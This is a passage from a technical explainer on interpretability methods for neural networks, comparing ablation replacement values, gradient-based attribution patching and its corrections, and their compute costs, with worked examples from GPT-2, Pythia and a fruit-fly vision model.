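a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

M(X) is the network's ordinary prediction on a prompt X, and M(X, a) is its prediction with the component held at a. L is the loss that compares the two, and E averages over the task's prompts. The component's importance is the loss that remains at a*. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

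Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a replacement that is independent of the current prompt, so they all delete everything the component conveyed about it. Each uses either one fixed constant or constants picked at random, so its expected loss is either the loss of one constant or an average over several. Neither can be lower than the loss of the best constant, a*. Since using a* removes just as much information as the other methods do, Li and Janson attribute any extra loss under another method to spoofing.

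For the component that writes 5 or 1, the squared error averaged over both kinds of prompt is 313 with zero ablation, 288 with resampling, 160 with the mean and 144 with the optimised constant, which is √13, or about 3.61. If the reader had been linear, the mean would have been the best constant, which is how Li and Janson explain when mean ablation is justified.

Li and Janson tested the method on the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the John-and-Mary task. For the median component, the optimal-ablation loss was 11.1 per cent of the zero-ablation loss, 17.7 per cent of the resampling loss and 33.0 per cent of the mean-ablation loss. These figures show how much the replacement matters, but the proof guarantees that they are below 100 per cent, so they alone can't show that the new measure is better. A comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative, because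 counterfactual values depend on the prompt and the proof doesn't cover them. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as perhaps the best of the older measures where good prompt pairs exist. Its ranking of the components correlated at 0.907 with the optimal-ablation ranking, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Agreement between two imperfect measures doesn't prove that either is right, but optimal ablation produced a similar ranking without anyone having to design prompt pairs.

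The choice of replacement value also matters when everything outside a circuit is ablated. For circuits of 1,000 edges on this task, the loss with optimised constants was 32 per cent lower than with counterfactual values, 62 per cent lower than with means and 88 per cent lower than with resampling. Li and Janson also compared circuits found by their search algorithm with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. The best circuit of the same size had 29 per cent less loss than the handmade one under optimal ablation, whereas circuits with fewer edges than the handmade one had 84 to 85 per cent less loss under the other methods. They argue that the smaller gap favours optimal ablation, since careful manual work had probably found the important parts. That is reasonable, but it uses the handmade circuit to evaluate a method that is meant to evaluate circuits.

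A third test concerned factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", an established procedure adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", which makes the right answer less likely. It then restores the original output of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimised constant, which separated the important layers more sharply from the rest. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas the highest figure for any group of five attention layers under noise was 20.2 per cent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 per cent under noise to 1.7 per cent with the constant.

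Li and Janson acknowledge that the method has limits. A component that normally sends strong, exact information may have no neutral value. An optimised constant may also activate routes through the network that it doesn't normally use for the task, though Li and Janson think this is unlikely for a complex task because leaving those routes idle would waste capacity. The best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, so a search through thousands of candidate circuits would have to refit the constants for each one.

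Using a loss as the metric has two further consequences. A loss measures how far the prediction moves but not in which direction, so a head gets a positive importance whether it makes the right answer more or less likely. The loss also compares the network with itself, so it has its minimum, zero, at the actual input. The gradient there is zero too, which makes every first-order score zero for any component and any replacement. A first-order estimate taken at the actual input therefore still needs a metric such as the logit difference, with the optimised constant used only as r_j.

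### Published circuits under different replacements

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the John-and-Mary task that kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced the heads outside it with means over other prompts. Those prompts contain three different names, so no name is repeated and there is no right answer. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, but the difference was significant only when they ablated whole heads, not edges. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the scores. The setting closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed used edges and only the token positions that the circuit specifies. Its median score was well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

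Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the mean. This fits the result for resampling, since a mean over a single prompt is a resampled value. A mean over a few prompts falls between a resampled value and a mean over many prompts, and it still contains traces of the names in its prompts.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of replacement. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model, and the original test ablated whole heads with resampled values. Miller and colleagues conclude that if the test had ablated edges, resampling would have lowered confidence in the circuit and means would have raised it. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Its accuracy differed dramatically between the two replacements, and a control in which Miller and colleagues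 ablated the entire model shows why. With means, the control's accuracy was about 33 per cent, the rate for guessing among three sports. With resampled values it was 0 per cent, because each value came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit itself also scored 0 with resampled values. That doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport and didn't claim a complete circuit.

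These comparisons leave open which replacement gives the right circuit. Miller and colleagues examined that question in two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One of them computes, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". An attention head in its second layer reads the input directly, but only to get the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation of that edge destroys the positional information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, whereas resampling puts back identical information, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling, but they treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. Measured against the resampling circuit, edge-level versions of all three methods were perfectly accurate in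 both models. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit unless the ablation is also specified.

Some findings hold under both zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani studied circuits for six tasks in five language models, mainly using zero ablation. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers used mostly the same parts from prompt to prompt, but removing one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as its own. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, there was little reuse between prompts, and removing a circuit hurt its own task much more than others. These conclusions held when Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

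The study's design helps explain why. Li and Subramani measured reuse by comparing circuits they had already selected with attribution scores. That half of the result involves no ablation, so the replacement value couldn't affect it. The other half compares ablations with one another, such as removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's. If zeros add roughly the same extra damage to both, the difference between them stays about the same. The percentages that Miller and colleagues examined compare an ablated model with an intact one, so the extra damage doesn't cancel out.

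### A test on every connection of a model

In all of these studies, the exact result depended on the replacement. Dhawan asked what happens to a gradient score when it assumes one replacement and the ablation uses another. He used flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system wired according to the connectome, the map of which nerve cells connect to which. The model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and its designers trained it to estimate motion in short film clips. All connections from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength. Dhawan calls each of these 604 groups a connection, and they are few enough to ablate every one.

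He did so in ten trained copies of the model and for two behaviours. The first was the motion that the model detects, in the true direction, when it views a moving pattern of stripes. The second used stripes that swap light and dark at each step, which the model perceives as moving backwards, and the metric was the strength of that backward motion. For each connection, Dhawan recorded the share of the metric that disappeared when he replaced the connection's current in one of four ways:

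- with nothing, which is zero ablation;
- with its average over time in the same clip;
- with its average over six other clips, in which the stripes move in three directions that the test never uses (the held-out mean);
- with the current, frame by frame, that it carries during the other behaviour.

This makes 48,320 effects, and he measured each of them three times because the computations on the graphics processor weren't exactly repeatable.

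The first-order score for zero ablation was the connection's strength times the slope of the metric with respect to that strength. Because the current is proportional to the strength, this equals the gradient times the inflow, summed over the connection's target cells and over time. For the other replacements, Dhawan subtracted the gradient times the replacement current, giving ∇f(x) · (x_j − r_j). He also computed path-integrated scores from a global baseline, scaling all 604 strengths together from zero to their trained values. In the versions for other replacements, he withdrew all the replacement currents at the same rate.

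The table compares each score with the single-connection ablations, and each cell gives one figure for each of the two behaviours. A rank correlation of 1 means the score puts all 604 connections in the same order as the ablations do. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score built for | Ablation | First-order, rank correlation | Global path, rank correlation | First-order, AUROC | Global path, AUROC |
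|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900, 0.886 | 0.777, 0.614 | 0.927 | 0.936 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190, 0.062 | 0.122, 0.007 | 0.933 | 0.918 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884, 0.860 | 0.565, 0.385 | 0.970 | 0.947 |
| Zero | Other behaviour | 0.279, −0.033 | 0.218, −0.061 | 0.943 | 0.927 |
| Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.813, 0.762 | 0.638, 0.118 | 0.961 | 0.948 |

The averages quoted earlier, 0.872 for matched first-order scores and 0.126 for mismatched ones, come from the two held-out-mean rows. Both kinds of score used the same gradient, but the mismatched ones estimated a different ablation from the one they were compared with. A researcher who saw only the lower figure might wrongly conclude that first-order scores don't work in this network.

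The evidence comes from one author and one architecture, and he tested the two behaviours mostly with simple striped patterns. Flyvis is a recurrent network, in which signals circulate over time, not a language model. The mismatch follows from the formula and will arise in any network, but its size depends on how much of each inflow is constant and how much varies with the input. That balance could be quite different in a transformer.

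When the score had the wrong baseline, its AUROC for finding the important connections fell only from 0.970 to 0.933. Dhawan had expected attribution to do much worse. Before the runs, he predicted in writing that AUROC for the second behaviour would be no higher than 0.75 in at least six of the ten models, but the averages were 0.94 to 0.95.

A score can rank the top connection correctly and still be wrong about nearly everything else. This can happen in a small example with four connections into a linear reader, where first-order scores are exact.

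| Connection | Gradient | Inflow | Mean inflow | Score for zero | Score for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 3 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Connection A ranks first under both replacements because the metric is very sensitive to it and both scores include the gradient. The order of the other three reverses between the two replacements, because B's inflow is almost entirely constant and D's varies freely. The rank correlation between the two columns is therefore only 0.2, even though the most important connection is the same in both. Something similar probably happened in flyvis, where connections that feed sensitive cells would have scored high whichever vector multiplied the gradient.

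The correlation was low even among the 100 connections with the largest measured effects, so the hundreds of connections with effects too small to rank don't explain it. In that group, Dhawan found a correlation of only 0.132 for the scores built for a zero baseline, against 0.783 for the matched scores. Mismatched baselines also made the search for top connections somewhat less accurate. An AUROC of 0.933 means that an average member of the true top 20 has about 39 of the 584 other connections ranked above it, compared with about 18 at 0.970. The 20 highest scores included about 13 of the true top 20 when the baselines matched and fewer than 10 when they didn't.

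Even when Dhawan built the path-integrated scores for the right replacement, their rank correlations were 0.565 and 0.385, compared with 0.884 and 0.860 for the first-order scores. He points out that moving all connections together along one global path isn't the same as integrating along 604 separate paths, but he didn't test whether this caused the gap. It is the most likely explanation, because the gradients on a global path come from a network in which all the other connections are weakened too. A first-order score uses the gradient in the intact network, and removing one connection out of 604 is often a small enough change for that gradient to predict the effect well.

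Two details support this reading. The global path also trailed in rank correlation for zero ablation, so the held-out mean can't be the cause. And for the held-out mean, the path scores added up to the total change in the metric with a median error of about half a per cent of the intact model's output, which suggests that 20 points on the path were usually enough. (The check is less reliable for the second behaviour, whose metric was close to zero in several models.)

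The mean must come from other inputs, and Dhawan used the average over the same clip only as a cautionary example. Averaging a connection's current over time removes its flicker, but stripes moving left and stripes moving right still leave different averages. Replacing the current with such an average therefore preserves some of the stimulus information that the ablation was meant to remove. For single connections, the distortion was moderate. The true top 20 under this mean and under the held-out mean shared about 16 members, and the rank correlations between the two sets of effects were 0.785 and 0.699. The leak became obvious when Dhawan replaced almost all connections at once. Small sets of intact connections seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour, although 13 of the 16 sets had no route from the light-sensitive cells to the output.

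The leak also helped produce an apparent biological finding, that the two gradient methods disproportionately missed inhibitory connections, which suppress their target cells. Measured against the same-clip ablations, 56 and 63 per cent of the important connections the methods missed were inhibitory, compared with about 48 per cent of all important connections. With held-out means and matched scores, the figures were 44 and 50 per cent, close to the inhibitory share of all important connections. Dhawan changed both the replacement and the scores between the two analyses, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the difference.

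Language-model experiments can leak in the same way. Li and Janson average each component's output separately for every token position, but the prompts in their John-and-Mary data differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own value. They therefore use a single mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

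## What does each method cost?

The easiest way to compare how much computation the methods need is to count passes through the network. A forward pass runs a prompt through the network once and produces the metric, and a backward pass then produces the gradient for all components. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, so a forward pass counts as one unit here and a backward pass as two.

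### A model with 156 components

Suppose a model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so it has N = 156 components. The metric is a single number at the output, the replacement value is zero, and each path has m = 5 points.

Exact ablation runs the intact network once, then once more with each of the 156 components ablated, for 157 runs. First-order scores take one forward and one backward pass, which use 3 units of compute. The dot products that turn the gradient into 156 scores add almost no compute. A global path repeats the two passes at each of its five points, for 15 units. Giving every component its own path repeats them 156 × 5 times, for 2,340 units.

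| Method | Formula | Zero replacement | Values from another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | N + 1 | 157 | 158 |
| First-order score | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Global path | 3m | 15 | 16 |
| Separate single-component paths | 3Nm | 2,340 | 2,341 |

The last column adds one forward pass on the other prompt, which supplies the replacement values for all components at once. *MINAR* (2026), which adapts these scores to graph neural networks, states that EAP-IG takes m times as much compute as the first-order version. The factor in the table is 4 rather than 5 because both methods run the other prompt only once.

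The path figures assume that one of the five points is the actual input and that its forward pass also supplies the inflows. Using midpoints instead would require one extra forward pass. Since all 156 separate paths end at the same actual input, a program could compute the gradient there once and reuse it, reducing the total from 2,340 to 1,875.

The separate paths reproduce exact ablation but take about 3m times as much compute, where m is the number of points per path, however many components there are. Even with one point per path, they would take three times as much. The global path takes about a tenth as much compute as ablation, but it measures something different.

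Two units is probably too high an estimate for a backward pass. In training, each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of similar size in the backward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. Attribution needs only the input gradients. Without the weight gradients, a backward pass takes closer to one unit, and the three gradient methods take about 2, 10 and 1,560 units with zero replacement, which doesn't change the order of the methods.

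Every figure is also for a single prompt. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the compute for exact patching is proportional to the number of prompts times the number of components. For 100 prompts, ablation takes 15,700 units and first-order scores take 300. Mean replacement adds a forward pass for each prompt in the average, but the same means can be reused for all later ablations. Optimised constants take much more compute, because each component needs its own training run before the first ablation.

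The first-order count doesn't depend on N, so its advantage increases as the components get smaller and N grows. If each of the 12 MLP layers has 3,072 neurons and we score these one by one along with the heads, ablation takes 37,009 passes, while the gradient still takes 3 units. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats a neuron at each token position as a separate component. Counted this way, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

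### Many sources and many targets

Sometimes a researcher wants to measure the effects of many sources on many targets, rather than on the metric alone, such as the effect of each head on each neuron in a later layer. Each ablation run removes one source and shows the change in every target, so ablating S sources takes S + 1 units. Each backward pass starts from one target and gives the first-order effect of every source on it, so computing first-order scores for T targets takes 1 + 2T units.

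When the sources are the 12 heads of one layer and the targets are the 3,072 neurons of the MLP layer directly above them, at one token position, ablation needs 13 forward passes. The gradients need the equivalent of 1 + 2 × 3,072 = 6,145 forward passes, which is more than 450 times as much compute, and ablation is also exact. With all 156 components as sources, the two methods need the same compute at 78 targets.

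Ablation takes even less compute if the researcher only wants to know how an inflow affects one reader, because she then reruns only that reader. The last MLP layer in the example has 156 inflows: one from the embedding, 144 from heads and 11 from earlier MLP layers. Rerunning this layer takes less than a twelfth of a forward pass, so removing every inflow in turn takes less than 13 full passes. For direct effects on the output, the reader is just the final normalisation and the readout. Kramár and colleagues point out that these effects are so easy to compute for all components that nobody needs to approximate them.

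Measuring an edge's effect on the final output requires a separate run for each edge, because the change from removing one inflow to one reader has to pass through all the later layers. A head reads the stream three times, for its queries, its keys and its values (the information it passes on). If we count each of these as a separate reader and include the embedding and the readout, the 12-layer model has 32,491 edges.

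Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score all these edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. One backward pass is enough because it gives the gradient at every reader's input. They compared these scores with exact patching only in a small attention-only model, because patching every edge of GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute. They also tested Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a search method that patches edges and discards those with little effect. ACDC tests each edge about once, so its number of forward passes grows with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as they write.

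Whether integrated gradients is slower than ablation also depends on what is being measured. In one argument that it can be faster, two layers have d features each and d² connections between them. Ablation would need d² forward passes, while integrated gradients would need m gradients for each of the d target features. With d = 768 and m = 5, that is 589,824 forward passes compared with 3,840 gradients.

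The figure of d² ablations is right for measuring the effect of each connection on the final output, but too high for measuring the effect of each source feature on each target feature. The second measurement takes only 768 ablations and one intact run, because each ablation shows the change in all the targets. Integrated gradients is slower for this second measurement, since it takes 3,840 backward passes and 5 forward passes.

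For effects on the final output, fewer than d × m backward passes can be enough. If the sources add directly to the targets' inputs, one backward pass per path point covers every connection, so 5 passes are enough. Each target needs its own backward pass only when a nonlinear step lies between source and target, because the gradient must then pass back through that step separately for each target. Both low counts assume that all the sources share a path, so the scores may not match the results of the 589,824 ablations.

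### Caching, batching and memory

Removing a component doesn't affect the layers before it, so if the program has stored the stream from the intact run, it can restart just after the removed component. Averaged over the 12 layers, this saves about half of each run, so 156 ablations take roughly as much compute as 80 full passes. Because language models process text from left to right, a patch at one token position leaves earlier positions unchanged, and the program can reuse those too. Separate single-component paths get the same savings because their backward passes can stop at the component, so they still take far more compute than ablation.

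Batching can save time, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. A graphics processor can run many copies of a prompt at once, each with a different component missing. It can also batch the points on a path. A small model on a short prompt leaves much of the processor idle, so a batch of ablations may take little longer than a single run. With a large model or a long prompt, one copy can already use most of the processor, so batching may save little time.

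Computing gradients takes more memory than running a forward pass alone. In a forward pass, the program can discard most of a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has its input. A backward pass needs those values again, so the program must keep them for all layers or spend extra time recomputing them. Computing gradients at several points along a path adds little memory if the points run one at a time, but running them in a batch multiplies the memory needed. The results can also be large. At four bytes per number, storing one score for each of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs takes about 11 gigabytes.

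### Measured running times

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed several methods on film reviews. They scored input tokens rather than network components, but the methods need the same kinds of passes. The removal method, value zeroing, zeroes token representations and reruns the model many times. The table gives the average seconds per review.

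| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 points | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Reading off attention weights requires no backward pass. Input times gradient took 2 to 2.5 times as long. It would have taken three times as long if a backward pass took as long as two forward passes, so the result fits the lower estimate for attribution, although the timings include other overheads. Integrated gradients took 10 to 11 times as long as input times gradient, not 16 times. Batching may explain part of the gap, because Huang and Chan ran the points in batches of eight, a size they chose partly to limit memory use. Value zeroing was slowest because the input had many tokens and only one output was of interest. With few sources and many targets, the order could reverse.

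The gap is much wider for edges. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours (18,000 seconds) to find a circuit for one prompt of the John-and-Mary type in GPT-2 Large. First-order edge scores and EAP-IG each took less than 10 seconds on the same task. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads, or about 811,000 edges when counted as before. If the search tested them all, it took about 0.02 seconds per edge. *Query Circuits* attributes the time to two forward passes per edge. A program that stores the other prompt's activations needs only one, but even in half the time, the search would still take hours.

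Zhang and Wang put the compute for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. A global path could hardly take that long, so the figure presumably refers to separate paths. They propose a correction that needs less compute and adds the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate. Computing this term takes one forward and two backward passes, or 5 units by the count used here. But each correction applies to only one component, and patching that component exactly takes 1 unit and leaves no error. Unless a program can share the extra passes among many components, running the ablation takes less compute than correcting the estimate.

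### Screening first, then exact checks

Researchers usually want to find the few components with large effects, and they can combine the methods to do so. Kramár and colleagues score every component by gradient, then patch the components exactly in order of score size, largest first. For the 32,491 edges of the 12-layer model, gradient scoring with replacement values from another prompt takes 4 units. Patching the top 300 edges exactly brings the total to 304, less than one per cent of the units needed to patch every edge. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this procedure found the most important components with fewer passes than several alternatives, such as patching in random order or in groups.

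Exact checks catch components that the approximation scored too high, but miss those it scored too low to be checked. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk with two additions. The first recomputes the attention weights exactly after a change in a query or key and uses the gradient only from there on, which takes less compute than two forward passes for all heads together. The second repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, so that opposing direct and indirect effects are less likely to cancel. In the 12-layer model, this adds 12 backward passes and brings the total to about 30 units. That is a fifth of the compute needed to ablate 156 components, and the total stays the same for tens of thousands of neurons.

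They also offer a test for missed components. The researcher sets aside the top-scoring components and patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, she compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the screen could have missed. The test assumes that the effects of components in a subset roughly add up.

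For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching, since there are few layers and the gradient may poorly predict the effect of such a large change. Testing learned features exactly can take fewer runs than there are features, because most are inactive on any given token. Kramár and colleagues cite a case with 10 to 20 active features per token in a layer of 500 neurons. Zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing, so the researcher can skip it. If she instead patches in values from another prompt, she must also patch the features that are active on that prompt.

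Exact runs on some components can also improve the scores of components that aren't patched. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* relies on the observation that, on one prompt, the first-order errors of many components have the same sign. The method patches a small sample of components, drawn evenly from high and low scores, and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured score. If three sampled components have effects 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 above their estimates, every other estimate rises by 0.2. The remaining exact runs check the largest scores. With 256 exact measurements per layer on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the same running time was used only to check the largest scores.

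A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For average effects over many prompts, the method measures each component's typical error on a few calibration prompts and adds it to the component's average score on the others. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent without any exact run on the prompts under analysis. Using the calibration measurements alone as the average effects gave errors 6 to 15 times as large. The calibration runs also take compute, but the paper projects that the correction will save enough to make up for this within a few thousand prompts.

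## How well do first-order scores predict exact ablation?

Gradient-based screening works only if the important components score high enough to be selected for exact ablation. Most of these screens use attribution patching, whose scores have closely matched exact ablation results in some experiments and run opposite to them in others.

### Attribution patching step by step

Nanda's version needs two prompts that differ in one detail. In the clean prompt, John gives the bag and the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag and the right answer is "John". The metric in both runs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher then takes four steps:

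1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric in the corrupted run, which gives the gradient for every stored output.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted output from the clean one and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient.

Suppose a head writes (2, 1) in the clean run and (0.5, 1.5) in the corrupted run, where the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the head's output is (1, −0.4). The clean output minus the corrupted output is (1.5, −0.5), so copying the clean output into the corrupted run should raise the logit difference by about 1.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 1.7. If the real patch raises it by 1.5, the first-order estimate is 0.2 too high.

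The same estimate has an older use in network pruning, where it helps engineers choose which parts of a network to remove to make it smaller or faster. Kramár and colleagues trace it to pruning papers from 2016 and 2017. An important component with a low score is a problem in both fields. An engineer who prunes it will notice when she tests the smaller network, but a researcher looking for a mechanism may never check it. Nanda therefore worries much more about these false negatives than about false positives, which are unimportant components with high scores.

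### Small changes and large ones

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of individual heads and for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside them. They also agreed well for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. The estimates were poor for that layer and for the entire residual stream.

A linear estimate works well for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is the largest change one can make at a given point. The first MLP layer writes to the stream when it contains little else, so its output makes up much of the total. Nanda adds that in GPT-2 small this layer seems to extend the embedding, and later layers use its output to identify the token. Because tokens are discrete, there is no particular reason for the metric to change linearly between the vectors for two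 names.

He had expected a near-perfect estimate for the stream just before the readout, where the logit difference is almost linear, but layer normalisation made it inaccurate. In a simple example, the stream has two coordinates, normalisation divides it by its length, and the metric is the first coordinate of the result. If the corrupted stream is (−3, 4) and the clean one is (3, 4), patching the whole stream raises the metric from −0.6 to 0.6, a change of 1.2. The gradient at the corrupted stream is (0.128, 0.096), so the estimated change is only 0.128 × 6 = 0.768.

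Freezing the normalisation factor at 5 gives the exact answer, 6/5 = 1.2, because both streams have the same length, so the factor doesn't change in the real patch either. Kramár and colleagues think freezing would probably help with patches of the whole stream, but they didn't test it.

The estimates were also large for some heads that had little effect when actually patched. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which change where they attend when another head fails and then take over its function. Nanda's explanation is that the heads' responses are nonlinear but nearly cancel over the full change from one prompt to the other, and a slope taken at one end doesn't capture the cancellation. He considers this error useful because it points to redundant heads that exact patching would miss.

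Nanda used these results and his understanding of the architecture to guess where else the method would work. He expected good estimates near the end of the network and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight moving from 0.3 to 0.7. He expected bad estimates at the embedding, in circuits that depend heavily on MLP layers, and wherever a crucial attention weight starts very close to 0 or 1.

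### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each token it can attend to a logit, the product of a query and a key. A function called the softmax turns these logits into weights that add up to 1. If there are two tokens with logits s and 0, the weight on the first is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

and its slope with respect to s is w(1 − w). The slope is largest when the weights are equal and shrinks towards zero as either weight approaches 1.

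With s = 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.000335. Removing the 8 leaves two equal logits, so the weight falls to 0.5, a change of 0.4997. The first-order estimate of this change is 8 × 0.000335 = 0.0027, which is too small by a factor of about 186.

| Logit before | Logit after | Exact change in weight | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −0.4997 | −0.0027 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.4997 | 2 |
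| 0.85 | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| 8 | 6 | −0.0021 | −0.0007 |

The estimate depends on which run supplies the gradient. Starting from equal logits, the slope is 0.25, so the estimate for adding 8 is 2, which is four times the true change and more than any attention weight could rise. Nanda considers this kind of error acceptable because it produces a false positive. The third row shows a moderate change, for which he expected the approximation to work, and the estimate is about a tenth too small. In the last row, the estimate is a third of the true change, but the attention weight hardly moves, so the error rarely matters.

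Kramár and colleagues take the gradient in the clean run, where a head may attend to the right token with near certainty, and insert values from another prompt. The problem in the first row can arise when patching in this direction. In Pythia-12B, they found many false negatives among queries and keys, and in many of these cases the replacement substantially changed an attention weight.

The repair computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the program computes new attention weights from the replacement query and the original keys, subtracts the old weights, and multiplies the differences by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights. In the example, if the metric changes by 2 for each unit of attention that moves from one token to the other, the repaired estimate is 2 × 0.4997 = 0.9994, whereas the ordinary estimate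 is about 0.005.

Calculating the effect of replacing each key requires a shortcut because one key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing all the weights for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But replacing one key changes only one logit at each position. The other tokens' weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight on the replaced key determines all the rest. If that weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the others together rise from 0.4 to 0.8, each doubling. With this shortcut, the time grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention.

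The repair covers only components that feed straight into the softmax. A neuron in an early layer may also matter because it changes a key several layers later. Its score still comes from a gradient through that layer's softmax, so it can be far too small if the softmax is saturated.

### Effects that cancel

A gradient estimate can also fail when every part of the network is nearly linear. Suppose that removing a component lowers the metric by 10 through its direct route to the output. The component also drives a later layer that counteracts it, and losing that indirect route raises the metric by 9. The true total effect is a drop of 10 − 9 = 1. If slight curvature in the later layer makes the estimated indirect effect 9.99, which is 11 per cent too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

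Kramár and colleagues' second fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. This amounts to holding the layer's output at its original value. The component's score is the sum of the absolute values of the estimates from all these passes, divided by the number of layers minus one. The divisor excludes the pass that blocks the component's own layer because its estimate is always zero.

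In a model with 12 layers, blocking the opposing layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01. The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.92. It is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, since a model with 36 layers would give about 0.30. GradDrop doesn't reliably correct the size of an effect, but both scores are far above 0.01, so the component is more likely to be checked exactly.

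To test whether cancellation explained why neurons were missed, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. For the three large false negatives that GradDrop corrected most clearly, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The two high ratios are consistent with cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the opposing effects must both have been indirect.

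### The 2024 tests on Pythia

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching and AtP*, their version with both repairs, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Some tests used the query, key, value and output of each head as components, and others used single MLP neurons. They counted each component separately at each token position. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

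Three tests each used a single pair of prompts. The first pair was about which country a city is in, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the other. The second resembled the John-and-Mary task, and the third consisted of two unrelated pieces of ordinary text. Two other tests averaged over many pairs, including 120 pairs built from six names.

They compared the gradient methods with four alternatives:

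- patching components one by one in an uninformed order;
- estimating each component's effect from random subsets, as in their test for missed components;
- patching fixed groups, then the members of the groups with the largest effects;
- patching groups within groups, so that the search narrows in stages.

Each method's score was the number of forward passes it needed to find and exactly measure the K components with the largest true effects, for many values of K. A perfect ordering would need K passes. Ordinary attribution patching clearly beat all four alternatives, and the repairs improved it further.

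For attention components on the city prompts in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. For neurons, GradDrop moved the largest false negatives much closer to their true ranks. Few of the important components were hard to find. When Kramár and colleagues required finding only 90 per cent of the top components instead of all, the misses affected the result much less.

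A carefully matched pair of prompts keeps most activations the same, which favours a linear estimate, so the unrelated pair was a useful check. The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated pair. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both GradDrop and the softmax repair for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

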